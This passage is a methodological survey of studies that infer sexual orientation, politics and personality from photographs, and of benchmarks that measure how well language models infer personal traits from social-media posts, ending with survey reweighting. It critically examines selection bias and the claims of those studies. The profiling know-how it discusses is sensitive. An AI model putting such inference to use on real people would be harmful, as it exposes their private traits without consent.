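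Dawei Wang then altered the photographs and measured how well the model still worked. In one series of tests, a growing rectangle covered the middle of each picture until only a thin border remained. In another, increasing blur reduced each picture to a single colour. The table compares the results with those of the other two studies.

| AUC with one photograph per person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
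| Wang and Kosinski: whole picture | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner: whole picture | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner: 5 × 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Dawei Wang: whole picture | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Dawei Wang: middle half covered | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Dawei Wang: all but a 3% border covered | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Dawei Wang: 5 × 5 pixels | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Dawei Wang: a single pixel | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The model did better than chance even with most of the face hidden. The border of a picture doesn't show the jaw or nose, so some of the information must have come from the background, the lighting or something else at the edges. An AUC of 0.61 is only modestly better than guessing, although Wang calls several of these effects "huge".

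These figures do not measure how much of the original accuracy came from the face and how much from its surroundings, because the two parts of a picture share information. A bright room, for example, lights up both the face and the wall behind it. For men, covering the middle half of the picture removed less than half of the model's advantage over guessing, but the face may have contributed more than that.

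Wang measured the brightness of the face and the background separately. Gay men's photographs were brighter than heterosexual men's in both areas, by about the same amount. Lesbians' photographs were darker than heterosexual women's in both. Wang and Kosinski had linked gay men's brighter faces to testosterone, which can darken skin, but hormones cannot change the brightness of the background. Lighting, filters or the choice of place would explain the differences in both areas.

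The 5 by 5 pixel results are also consistent with much of the colour information in Leuner's data coming from differences between the websites Leuner used. Colour alone gave Leuner an AUC of 0.72 for women, but gave Wang only 0.57 with photographs from a single site. The comparison isn't exact, because Leuner's model used the colours directly, whereas Wang enlarged the blurred pictures and passed them through VGG-Face, and because Wang's sample was limited to white people.

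For men, the AUC of 0.64 in Wang's dissertation is well below the original 0.81. Wang suggests that a smaller sample may explain the gap, and the dissertation's sample did include about a third fewer men than the original study. But it included about 50 percent more women, and the result for women was slightly lower too. The gap for men may also exist because gay men on the site Wang and Kosinski used presented themselves more distinctively.

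The dissertation concludes that dating photographs are unsuited to answering questions about face shape. It recommends photographs taken under standard conditions, with hair and other non-facial features hidden. Editing dating photographs cannot replace these controls, because expression and camera angle change the apparent shape of the face.

### Signals meant for other people

Gelman and colleagues questioned whether a study of this kind can separate faces from social behaviour. "Gaydar", the supposed ability to recognise gay people, originally referred to how gay people recognised each other while remaining inconspicuous to everyone else. The dating site's users identified as gay and wanted other people to know it, so many of the distinctive features in their photographs may be deliberate signals.

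Wang and Kosinski hypothesised that a recognisable appearance makes a person more likely to come out. Gelman and colleagues instead proposed that a person decides to be open and then dresses, poses and grooms accordingly. Under either explanation, people who disclose their orientation have more of the visible cues than those who don't.

The replications cannot show how large this difference is, because Leuner and Dawei Wang used different photographs but labelled people in the same way, by the partner they publicly said they were looking for. Covering or blurring a picture can show which parts of it are informative, but not whether they would be equally informative for a gay man who keeps his orientation private. To find out, researchers would need photographs of people who had disclosed their orientation only to the researchers.

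Gelman and colleagues called the classification results interesting but objected to using them to make claims about gay people in general or about the origins of sexual orientation. They noted that no representative collection of photographs of gay or heterosexual people exists, so a lack of beards in the sample may reflect the particular website more than gay men in general. They recommended modelling differences between subgroups explicitly and adding a third category for uncertain classifications.

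### An unresolved reanalysis

In December 2024, Gelman posted an anonymous critique of the original data on his blog under the title *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. A psychologist had sent him the critique, which made two main claims about the files Wang and Kosinski had shared.

The first concerns the number of people. Wang and Kosinski had removed some users at random to balance their groups, so repeating the procedure should give slightly different numbers each time. The critics shuffled the data 5 million times and applied the procedure to each version. They always got between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians. The published article reports 3,947 and 3,441, both below these ranges. The critics concluded that someone had ordered the data by hand to produce the reported numbers. Gelman doubted that this was the only explanation, though he agreed that the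 dataset did not seem to have been put together quite as described. In a version of the files from February 2023, the numbers no longer varied between shuffles, but they still did not match the article.

The critics' more serious claim is that the published accuracy does not replicate even on the study's own data. They reported that every AUC was below 0.57 after a single reshuffle of the newer files. Gelman had not examined the data or run the code, and his post includes no response from Wang and Kosinski.

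The shared files also differ from the data behind the article. According to a notice in the code, Wang and Kosinski had removed some variables, added a little random noise and reordered the face measurements to protect people's anonymity, so the results could differ minimally. The fall from 0.81 to below 0.57 is larger than that, but it could have an innocent cause. For instance, if the reordering separated the face measurements from their labels, any model would drop to about 0.5. Checking this would require the original files.

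Leuner and Dawei Wang both predicted orientation better than chance from photographs outside the original dataset, so that finding does not depend on the files disputed in the reanalysis. The AUC of 0.81 for men from a single photograph still rests on those files, because neither replication came close to it.

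## Profile photographs and laboratory photographs compared

Dawei Wang ended the dissertation on dating photographs by recommending pictures taken under standard conditions. The psychologist Michal Kosinski led two studies of political orientation, one using profile photographs that people had chosen themselves and a later one using portraits taken in a laboratory. The model did better on the profile photographs, but the studies also differ in their participants, sample size and measure of political orientation.

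### A million profile pictures

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used one profile photograph from each of 1,085,795 people. About 978,000 were dating-site users in the United States, Canada and Britain. The other 108,000 were American Facebook users who had taken an online personality test between 2007 and 2012 and agreed to share their data. Software cropped each picture tightly around the face, and VGGFace2, a successor to the program used in the sexual-orientation study, turned the face into 2,048 numbers. A logistic regression then used these numbers to predict whether people called themselves liberal or conservative.

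Among the 862,770 American dating-site users, the AUC was 0.72. Human judges are right about 55 percent of the time in similar tasks. But liberals and conservatives differ in age, gender and ethnicity, which are often visible in a face, so Kosinski recalculated the AUC using only pairs of people who matched on all three.

| AUC for people in the test | All pairs | Matched pairs | All pairs, model trained on US dating-site users |
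|---|---|---|---|
| Dating site, US | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Dating site, Canada | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Dating site, UK | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Facebook, US | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Matching lowered the AUC by 3.5 points on average. For American dating-site users, the AUC fell from 22 to 18 points above chance, so most of the model's success did not come from recognising groups that lean conservative, such as older people and men.

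Software estimated the three characteristics used for matching, and its age estimates correlated only 0.65 with the ages people gave. This probably made little difference on Facebook, where the AUC was also 0.71 when Kosinski used people's stated age and gender and an assistant's judgement of their ethnicity. However, matching on these characteristics cannot remove confounding by others, such as income, religion or region. Kosinski said in an interview with Simmons (2021) for Stanford's business school that it was likely that liberals and conservatives differ in style, affluence and cultural norms, and that their pictures reflect this.

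The last column of the table shows a transfer test. The model trained on American dating-site users scored 0.71 on Facebook users, only 2 points below a model trained on Facebook users themselves. This is good evidence against errors specific to one site, because a model that had mainly learned how the dating site compressed its pictures would have done much worse on Facebook.

### The people who did not pick a side

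The political labels for dating-site users came from a multiple-choice question. Kosinski kept only the users who chose "liberal", "conservative" or a stronger version of either, about half of the total. He excluded the 17 percent of users who chose "centrist", the 26 percent who did not know, and the 8 percent who chose another label, such as "green" or "libertarian".

The blog post *Facial recognition technology and political orientation* argued that leaving out centrists and people who prefer not to state their politics made the task much easier than it would be with the general public. It called the 72 percent accuracy an upper bound. Kosinski had argued that accuracy could have been higher with more precise labels, sharper pictures or several pictures per person. Both could be right, because a better model might score above 72 percent on people who pick a side and still do worse on everyone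 else. The text models of Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues had a large gap of this kind, working fairly well for people with strong views but little better than guessing for moderates.

The rules for Facebook users were stricter. To count as conservative, a person needed a profile label such as "conservative" or "republican", and had to say that they tended to vote for conservative candidates and did not tend to vote for liberal ones. The rules for liberals mirrored these. Only 20 percent of respondents said they did not tend to vote for liberal candidates, as conservatives had to, and only 35 percent had the label required to count as liberal, so the rules must have excluded at least 45 percent of respondents. The stricter rules made the labels more reliable but also removed people with mixed views, which may help explain why the Facebook group had the highest AUC.

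Everyone in both groups had declared a political orientation and chosen their own picture, so a transfer test between the groups cannot reveal a bias that they share. Suppose that on both sites, 40 percent of declared conservatives and 20 percent of declared liberals tilt their heads in a certain way, while among people who declare nothing, 30 percent do so whatever their politics. A model that learns this cue on one site will have an AUC of 0.60 on both, so it will seem to transfer perfectly, but its AUC will be 0.50 among people who declare nothing.

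Kosinski also compared the face model with a 100-item personality questionnaire. The five trait scores from the questionnaire predicted the politics of Facebook users with an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.73 for a single photograph. *Facial recognition technology and political orientation* objected that only 98 items were used, because the other two had helped to define the political labels. Leaving those two out was correct, since the labels would otherwise have been predicted partly from the answers that defined them. But the comparison is still uneven, because the face model had 2,048 numbers per person and the questionnaire model had five. A model that used each answer separately might have done better, since one item was about whether too much tax money goes to support artists.

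### What remains in a cropped picture

To find out what the model might be using, Kosinski measured several features of the Facebook photographs. Head angle alone gave an AUC of 0.58, with liberals tending to face the camera more directly, and emotional expression gave 0.57. Facial hair and glasses were almost useless, at 0.51 to 0.52. Together, these features reached only 0.59, but Kosinski accepted that better measures of more such features might explain the whole result.

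A model may be using clothing as a cue, even in a tightly cropped picture. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, studied pictures that candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections had supplied to the public broadcaster. They cropped each picture to a small square around the face and removed the colour, because red and blue stand for the Danish left and right. Their model classified 65 percent of the men correctly, but a map showed that it relied partly on their shirt collars. With a closer crop, accuracy for men fell to 61 percent, the same as for women. The test groups for men and women had only about 500 people in total, so part of the fall could be chance.

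Nearly all these candidates belonged to a party with a known ideology, so few could exclude themselves from the sample by not disclosing their politics. They still chose how to look in their photographs, and the model was more likely to classify smiling candidates as right-wing. Rasmussen and colleagues suggested that politicians on the left and right may have different incentives to smile.

Some critics reject this whole line of research. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) argues that models that infer traits such as sexuality or neuroticism from appearance revive physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces. VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features* criticised the 2021 study on similar grounds, quoting notes in which Kosinski called physiognomy unscientific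 but added that some of its claims may have been correct by accident. Kosinski told Simmons that the study was about pictures of faces, which also contain non-biological factors such as self-presentation and image quality. That fairly describes the 2021 study, but the laboratory study makes a stronger claim about faces themselves.

### Standardised portraits

For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2024), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang used portraits of 591 people recruited at a private university in 2018 and 2019. The participants put on a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery and shaved off any facial hair. They cleaned their faces until a fresh wipe showed no trace of make-up, and pulled back their hair with pins and a headband. They sat upright against a plain background, with the camera at eye level. The researchers checked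 that both ears looked the same size to make sure the head was facing straight ahead. They asked participants to breathe out slowly, relax their faces and close their mouths. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture and cropped it from the hairline to the chin.

Participants stated their politics only in a five-question questionnaire about their voting and their general, social and economic views. They didn't have to disclose their politics publicly, which kept moderates in the sample. Kosinski and colleagues subtracted the part of each person's score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. They then trained a model to predict the rest from the face, each time leaving out the person it would be tested on. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was r = 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

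Dolan (2024), in *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*, called the accuracy surprising. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's scores, though it may be surprising that the correlation is not zero.

The controls seem to have worked well. Among the white participants, software found no link between politics and expression, skin colour or eye colour, and hair and background barely affected the predictions. Lower face size was the only measured facial feature clearly related to politics, with conservatives tending to have larger lower faces. The model also used the area around the eyes and eyebrows, and the protocol did not undo eyebrow plucking or shaping.

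Kosinski and colleagues concluded that "inherent facial characteristics" are linked to politics, but their result does not show that the facial differences are inborn. A standard portrait removes only the effects of choices a person can undo before the picture is taken. As they point out, diet, illness and sunlight can also change a face over the years.

The article also reports that human raters did about as well as the model (r = 0.21), but this figure is much less reliable. Online workers gave each face an average of 8.6 ratings. A single rating correlated with the person's politics at only 0.02, and the average of eight ratings at 0.10. The 0.21 is the highest of 15 results and comes from averages of 11 ratings, which were available for only 145 faces. With 13 ratings, the correlation fell back to 0.02. If rating errors were independent, averaging 11 ratings would raise a correlation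 of 0.02 to only about 0.07 (0.02 × √11), so much of the 0.21 is probably chance.

### Putting the two results on one scale

A correlation can be converted to an AUC by treating political orientation as two groups of equal size, with normally distributed model scores. The gap between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

and the AUC is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d/√2. For r = 0.22, d is 0.45 and the AUC is about 0.62. Kosinski and colleagues converted in the other direction and put the 2021 result at r = 0.38.

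The AUC of 0.62 is 10 points below the 0.72 for profile photographs. A fairer comparison is with the 0.68 for matched pairs, since both figures allow for age, gender and ethnicity. The remaining gap of about 6 points might seem to measure the effect of self-presentation.

However, the dating-site model was trained on about 1,460 times as many people, and the laboratory results suggest that 591 people were too few. Age, gender and ethnicity alone predicted people's original political scores with r = 0.23, and adding the face predictions raised this to 0.31. But a model trained to predict the original scores from photographs alone reached only 0.21, even though gender is usually easy to see in a face. With more examples, it would probably have learned to combine gender with the other facial differences.

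The studies also scored politics differently, which matters when comparing their results. The laboratory study used a graded scale that included moderates, while the dating-site study compared only people who had picked a side. Suppose political orientation follows a normal distribution and a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.22 with it. Comparing everyone above the median with everyone below it would give an AUC of about 0.60. Comparing only the top and bottom quarters, which leaves out half the people, would give about 0.66. Excluding people in the middle could therefore account for much of the gap, although dating-site users who answered "don't know" were not necessarily moderates.

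Self-presentation may still have helped the dating-site model, but these two results cannot show by how much. A better comparison would use a profile picture and a standard portrait of each person, with the same political scale and the same number of training examples.

The laboratory study also replaced one kind of selection with another. Its participants averaged 22 years old and were mostly liberal, so the model had few conservatives to learn from. They also had to agree to be photographed without make-up or facial hair, a requirement that probably kept some people away. Kosinski and colleagues argued that the shortage of conservatives and the participants' youth made their estimate too low. That is plausible, but a sample from one university can also have its own confounders. If student athletes there were more conservative than other students, for example, the model could have learned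 to recognise athletes.

### From students to politicians

Kosinski and colleagues also tested a version of the model, trained on the white participants, on official portraits of 3,401 politicians. Its predictions correlated with party at 0.13 overall (an AUC of about 0.57), 0.15 in the United States and Canada, and 0.08 in Britain. The politicians could choose their own clothes, grooming and expression, but the model had learned from portraits in which these hardly varied. Its small success is therefore better evidence of a link between facial features and politics than the same result would be from a model trained on one set of profile pictures and tested on another.

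Gender does not explain the result, because the correlation was 0.12 among women and 0.10 among men. But voters and parties had selected these politicians. Kosinski and colleagues criticised earlier studies of politicians because left-wing and right-wing voters may prefer different faces. If conservative voters favour candidates with large jaws, conservative politicians will tend to have large jaws even if conservative voters do not. The test therefore supports the claim that the model works outside one university, but is weaker evidence about ordinary voters.

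### Personality scores from LinkedIn photographs

LinkedIn users choose pictures that employers will see. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used these pictures to estimate the Big Five personality traits of graduates from 110 American business schools. Another team had developed the program they used, working from volunteers' own photographs and questionnaire answers. In that team's tests, the program's estimates correlated with the volunteers' answers at between 0.14 and 0.36.

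The analysis excluded more than half of the 235,930 graduates. Of these graduates, 146,326 had a profile picture, and the program could process 109,555 of the pictures. Restricting the sample to people whose first job after graduation was in the United States left 96,909.

Guenzel and colleagues combined the five estimates according to how well they predicted pay. Men in the top fifth on the combined measure had starting pay 8.4 percent higher than men in the bottom fifth, and the difference for women was 11.8 percent. Adjusting for race, attractiveness, school, picture quality and other factors reduced the differences to 4.3 percent for men and 4.7 percent for women. A newer version, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), adds that people earn more when their estimated traits suit their occupation.

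The graduates did not take a personality test, and their pay was estimated from details such as job title, employer and location. The scores might predict careers because they reflect how well people present themselves to employers. The adjustments covered smiling, glasses, blur and signs of retouching but not, for instance, whether a person had paid for a professional portrait.

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* compared the study to other discredited attempts to read character from faces. Guenzel and colleagues had written that they did not advocate using the method in hiring. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary*, Guenzel urged caution about relying on traits that people cannot easily change. These statements address the ethics of the method but not doubts that it measures personality.

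Guenzel and colleagues compared LinkedIn pictures of 273 graduates with business-school directory pictures of the same people, taken about eight years earlier on average. A graduate who scored 0.10 higher than another in the directory picture scored about 0.06 to 0.07 higher in the LinkedIn picture on average, depending on the trait.

Guenzel and colleagues also report slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 for lines forced through zero, but these are almost no evidence of consistency. The scores average about 0.5, so a line through zero will have a slope close to 1 even if the scores from the two pictures are unrelated. With a standard deviation of 0.13, roughly that of the full sample, two unrelated sets of scores would give a slope of about 0.94.

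The ordinary slopes show that the program gives a person fairly similar scores from different pictures. This eases concerns about lighting and camera quality, but consistent scores can still be wrong. A program that responded only to ethnicity or attractiveness would also be consistent, and so could one that responded to glasses or smiles, because people may wear the same style of glasses or smile in the same way for years. Guenzel and colleagues tested the effect of smiling with laboratory pictures in which people posed with different expressions while their hair and lighting stayed much the same. The scores were stable between neutral and smiling pictures, so smiling alone is unlikely to explain the LinkedIn results.

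## Benchmarks of language models that infer traits from posts

General language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can guess a person's age, income or home town from posts without first learning from labelled profiles. But to measure how accurate these guesses are, researchers still need people whose traits are known, so self-selection can still distort the result.

### Profiles that a reader could label

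Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, built the test that most later work follows. They started with more than a billion Reddit comments from 2012 to early 2016 and kept those from 381 forums likely to reveal something personal, such as those for a city, a profession or new parents. This left about 50 million comments by 1.6 million users. Two members of the team then read randomly drawn profiles, looking for people whose comments contained personal information. The resulting dataset, PersonalReddit, has 520 profiles and 5,814 comments.

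The two annotators looked for eight traits and left a trait blank if they could not infer it. They rated each label for difficulty, from 1 for a trait stated outright to 5 for one that took considerable effort even with a search engine. They also rated their certainty from 1 to 5. They produced 1,184 labels in about 112 hours. The test used the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3 ("quite certain").

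Staab and colleagues tested nine models. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct for 85.5 percent of the labels, and one of its top three guesses was correct for 95.2 percent.

| Trait | Profiles with a usable label (of 520) | GPT-4's accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 (54%) | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 (45%) | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 (32%) | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 (23%) | 78.3% |
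| Education | 115 (22%) | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 (14%) | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 (8%) | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 (8%) | 62.5% |

The test covered about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight traits for each of 520 people). A trait counted only if a human reader had already found it in the person's comments or in the names of the forums. The annotators rated 74 percent of the labels 1 or 2 for difficulty, meaning that a comment stated the trait or made it fairly obvious.

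Requiring annotators to be certain makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes people whose traits are hard to infer. Both annotators labelled the same subset, about a quarter of the data, and agreed on 222 of 246 labels. GPT-4's accuracy on those 222 was 92.7 percent, compared with 85.5 percent before. Some of the increase probably comes from removing wrong labels and some from removing difficult cases, but the data are not enough to separate the two effects.

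Nobody asked the Reddit users about themselves, so a model's score measures its agreement with the annotators, including on labels the annotators got wrong.

Another test in the same paper used a Twitter dataset from PAN, a yearly competition in text analysis. Every author in that dataset has a gender label, even if the tweets reveal little about it. GPT-4 was right about the gender of 90 percent of 1,900 authors, compared with 97.8 percent on PersonalReddit. Selection may explain part of the gap, but the platforms and the amount of text also differ.

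Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial program that removes places, ages, job titles and similar details. For traits that people had stated outright, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent. Its accuracy on location fell from 86 to 55 percent, so it could often still infer location from indirect clues. But the sample still included people who had chosen to state such details, and people who name their city may also mention its streets and sports teams more often than people who keep their location private.

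### What the score leaves out

Let c be the share of all traits that annotators could label, a₁ the model's accuracy on those traits and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. Its accuracy over everyone is then

accuracy = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀.

For PersonalReddit, c is 0.256 and a₁ is 0.855. The data don't determine a₀, because the remaining traits have no usable labels. The accuracy over all eight traits of all 520 people could therefore be anywhere from 22 percent, if every guess about those remaining traits were wrong, to 96 percent, if all were right. Collecting more profiles in the same way would not narrow this range.

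Missing labels can greatly affect the measured accuracy for income. GPT-4 chose the correct one of five income bands for 25 of the 40 people with a usable label. If it were right for about 30 percent of the other 480, its accuracy over all 520 would be about 33 percent, roughly half the reported figure.

To measure how well a model infers the traits of a random user, researchers would have to draw people at random from the target population, including those who rarely write, and learn their traits from a source other than their posts. They would also have to score the model on every person, count a missing answer as a failure, and compare the model's score with the score from always giving the most common answer.

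### Invented people in SynthPAI

Staab and colleagues did not release PersonalReddit because it contains personal data. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 generated 300 fictional profiles, each with a writing style and values for the same eight traits, and language-model agents used these profiles to write 7,823 comments in 103 simulated discussions. Researchers can share the comments without exposing anyone, and the dataset does not depend on real people's decisions to join, post or disclose.

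Researchers know every trait of an invented person, including those that no reader could guess, but SynthPAI makes little use of this knowledge. A human reader reviewed the labels for each comment, and Yukhymenko and colleagues kept a trait only if the reader's conclusion matched the invented profile. This left 1,110 of 2,400 traits, or 46 percent. Testing models on the other 1,290 would have given a value of a₀ for these invented people.

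Human labels matched the true traits in the profiles 83 percent of the time. Such checks are rare, and PersonalReddit's labels cannot be checked this way. Their error rate may be lower, because real users often state a trait bluntly and the test left out uncertain labels.

SynthPAI also replaces real people's writing with a model's imitation of it. The agents had instructions to make their comments strongly reflect their profiles without stating the traits, whereas many real people reveal nothing about themselves. If GPT-4 writes complaints about night shifts for every invented nurse, a model with the same stereotype will identify the nurses, whether or not real nurses write this way.

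Yukhymenko and colleagues asked 40 people to distinguish SynthPAI comments from real Reddit comments, and only 51.9 percent of their answers were correct. Because the participants judged single comments, the result shows that the comments look human, but not that those generated for an invented nurse resemble a real nurse's comments.

Better evidence comes from tests of 18 language models, which ranked in much the same order on SynthPAI as on PersonalReddit. GPT-4 again did best, with 76 percent accuracy on SynthPAI. Claude 3 Opus, made by a different company, came close behind, so GPT-4 probably gained little from having written SynthPAI's text. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the lower scores on SynthPAI mainly to its lack of blunt self-disclosure. SynthPAI therefore seems to be a fair substitute for PersonalReddit when comparing models. This agreement does not show that either dataset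 resembles ordinary users' posts, because both keep only traits that a reader could find.

### SopriBench and posts with pictures

*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SopriBench, a benchmark that imitates posts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese platform for sharing pictures and short texts. The team first studied 318 real accounts, 161 from Rednote and 157 from Instagram, which they found by searching for tags on six subjects, including health, finances and family. They kept active personal accounts with plenty of background detail and rejected those that mostly showed close-ups or plain images.

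They used these accounts to describe typical ways in which posts reveal traits, but did not copy them into the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then generated 50 fictional users with up to 28 traits each, selected which traits to reveal, and planned the clues. Seven annotators revised the generated images so that the clues were visible but looked natural. The benchmark has 500 posts and 1,569 images. Of its 1,393 traits, 781 have planned clues, and only these count towards the scores.

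Peng and colleagues compared six methods of inference. Their own method, Argus, mainly uses GPT-5.5, with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models of Alibaba's Qwen family. They report the share of traits a method got right at any level of detail, and a Privacy Exposure Score:

score = Σ(g × s) / Σs.

Here g ranges from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a fully specific one, and s rates the trait's sensitivity from 1 to 5. Naming a person's city therefore scores lower than naming their street.

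| Method | Traits right at some level of detail | Privacy Exposure Score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 34% | 0.22 |
| Detector of self-disclosure in single posts | 40% | 0.28 |
| Text and images, one post at a time | 49% | 0.33 |
| Earlier system for visual clues | 54% | 0.38 |
| Single agent with search tools | 63% | 0.44 |
| Argus | 71% | 0.55 |

GPT-5.5 also graded the answers. Two people checked 546 of its decisions, which agreed with their final judgement on 94 percent of the matches between traits and 91 percent of the scores for detail. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the large differences between methods.

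Argus could use 71 percent of the planted clues, which amounts to about 40 percent of all the traits in the invented profiles. A method is not penalized for wrong claims about the 612 traits without clues. When Peng and colleagues removed the step in which Argus checks its evidence, the share of traits it got right rose to 74 percent, but the Privacy Exposure Score fell to 0.50. They say that SopriBench is meant for controlled comparisons, not for estimating how common such leaks are on a platform.

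Their human study tested only whether the material looked real. They recruited 104 people through blog posts, campus forums, mailing lists and acquaintances. Of the participants, 99 percent were aged 18 to 30, 57 percent worked in information technology, education or research, and about half used Rednote several times a day. Participants rated the invented profile they saw, on average, between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5 for different aspects of realism.

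The participants also tried to tell real photographs from generated ones. Peng and colleagues emphasise a weighted accuracy of 0.44 and call the performance near chance. That measure gives only half credit for a correct "probably" answer, so picking among the four answers at random would average 0.375, not 0.5. If every correct answer counts equally, the participants were right 61 percent of the time, so these young, frequent users could often spot the generated pictures.

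### Recent tests on real users

Some evaluations still use real profiles, but most of these find them through disclosure or careful annotation. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) presents a defence against such inferences and a dataset of newly collected Reddit profiles, labelled by the method of Staab and colleagues. The defence reduced the accuracy of openly available models to below 5 percent. Like the earlier dataset, the new one omits traits that an annotator could not find.

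In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested three methods, all using GPT-4o, on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit users who had shown their age and sex in tags beside their names. They removed non-English comments, direct statements of the traits and users with inconsistent labels, and limited the influence of extremely active users. This left 208 people and 93,591 comments.

| Method | Predictions completed | Success, all 208 users | Success, 143 users whom every method completed |
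|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method of Staab and colleagues | 96.6% | 92.1% | 94.8% |
| AutoProfiler | 69.2% | 57.0% | 82.2% |
| GraphProfiler | 100% | 84.6% | 85.3% |

AutoProfiler failed mostly on people with very long comment histories. Excluding everyone for whom any method failed to finish raises its score by 25 points, so a paper that reported only completed cases would greatly overstate its performance.

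The same study suggests that accuracy depends on a few revealing posts. GraphProfiler typically cited about 3 percent of a person's comments as evidence for a trait. Given only those comments, GPT-4o succeeded in 51.9 percent of cases, compared with 7.5 percent when given an equal number of random comments from the same person. Guessing would score far above 7.5 percent for sex, so the model presumably often gave no answer. People who never write revealing comments could be much harder to classify, even if they post just as often.

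Khan and colleagues also used SynthPAI, but kept only 700 of its 1,110 labels. The direct method scored 88.7 percent on these, compared with GPT-4's 76 percent on the full set. The difference is not a reliable measure of progress, because the labels differ and the newer study accepted less precise answers, such as an age range that included the right age.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, came closer to testing ordinary users. They used a 2018 survey in which participants reported their own traits and gave their Twitter names. Of 1,901 accounts, 1,384 were still available under the same name. Participants had volunteered for the survey, but they could be included without revealing a trait in their posts.

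OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did best on gender and worst on politics. Accuracy was above 50 percent in every case except o3 on politics, which Alizadeh and colleagues call substantially better than chance. That comparison overstates the models' performance because the researchers put everyone aged 25 to 64 in one category and merged the middle three of five answers on both social class and politics. The median age in the original sample was 33, so a program that always answered "25 to 64" would probably also have been right more than half the time.

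### Whether revealing profiles are the right sample

These benchmarks mostly come from privacy research, and their builders could reply that they should study revealing profiles. A stalker learns little from people whose posts reveal nothing, so how well a model exploits revealing posts matters more. The target population is then people whose posts reveal the trait to a careful reader, and PersonalReddit is a reasonable sample of them. It supports the conclusion that models have made this kind of investigation cheap. GPT-4 processed all 520 profiles in under half an hour for about $20, while Staab and colleagues put the cost of the human work at roughly $2,250.

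The reply does not extend to everyone who posts openly. The 480 PersonalReddit users without a usable income label suggest that a person can write in public for years without hinting at their income. The benchmarks also do not show how many people are at risk, because that depends on how many accounts across the platform reveal personal traits. For example, Lee and colleagues could test political inference on only 3,511 of the 42,906 debaters on Debate.org, because the others had not stated an affiliation with either of the two parties.

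The selection can also make the risk look smaller than it is. If a model infers a trait from a pattern that no human reader notices, the inference doesn't count towards its score on PersonalReddit, because the trait has no label. People who have been careful about what they write would want to know whether models can do this.

Wrong guesses can do harm too, and they may be most common among people whose posts reveal little. The models tested by Alizadeh and colleagues produced guesses even when an account was suspended and only its name and picture were visible. An employer or a police force using such a model would not know in advance which people resemble those in the benchmark.

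A model's confidence could help to separate reliable guesses from unreliable ones. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence in each guess, its F1 score was above 0.8 on the texts where it was most confident and about 0.5, no better than chance, where it was least confident. But all the texts came from people who had shown their politics. To test whether low confidence would also keep a model from labelling people who have not, a benchmark would have to include them and reward the model for declining to answer.

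## Reweighting a skewed sample to match a population

Researchers can try to repair a skewed sample by reweighting it, as pollsters routinely do. This can work well when researchers can observe what drove selection, but weights based on demographics can't correct for people's decisions about whether to disclose a trait.

### Post-stratification with two age groups

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults support a party, and has the opinions of 1,000 social-network users. The sample has too many younger people, who support the party less.

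| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the sample | 80% | 20% |
| Weight | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 |
| Support for the party | 30% | 60% |

Without weights, the estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 percent. Post-stratification divides each group's share of the population by its share of the sample, so each younger person counts as half a person and each older person as three. The corrected estimate is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48 percent.

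The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 200 older people now supply 60 percent of it. A common formula for effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is 500, half the actual sample size.

The estimate is right only if, within each age group, people in the sample support the party at the same rate as people outside it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (Hartman and Huang, 2022) calls such assumptions "strong and untestable".

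### Other ways to weight

Post-stratifying on several characteristics at once soon produces too many groups. Two genders, six age bands, five income bands and 50 states make 3,000 combinations, and a sample of 1,000 people would leave most of them empty.

Raking avoids this by matching one characteristic at a time. It adjusts the weights until the ages match the population, then adjusts them to match gender. The second step shifts the ages slightly, so raking repeats both steps until age and gender are both close to the population. Researchers need each person's characteristics and the population totals for each characteristic, but they don't need totals for each combination of characteristics. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) used raking to match a sample of X users to Pew's figures for the platform, so the weighted sample represents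 X users, not the general public.

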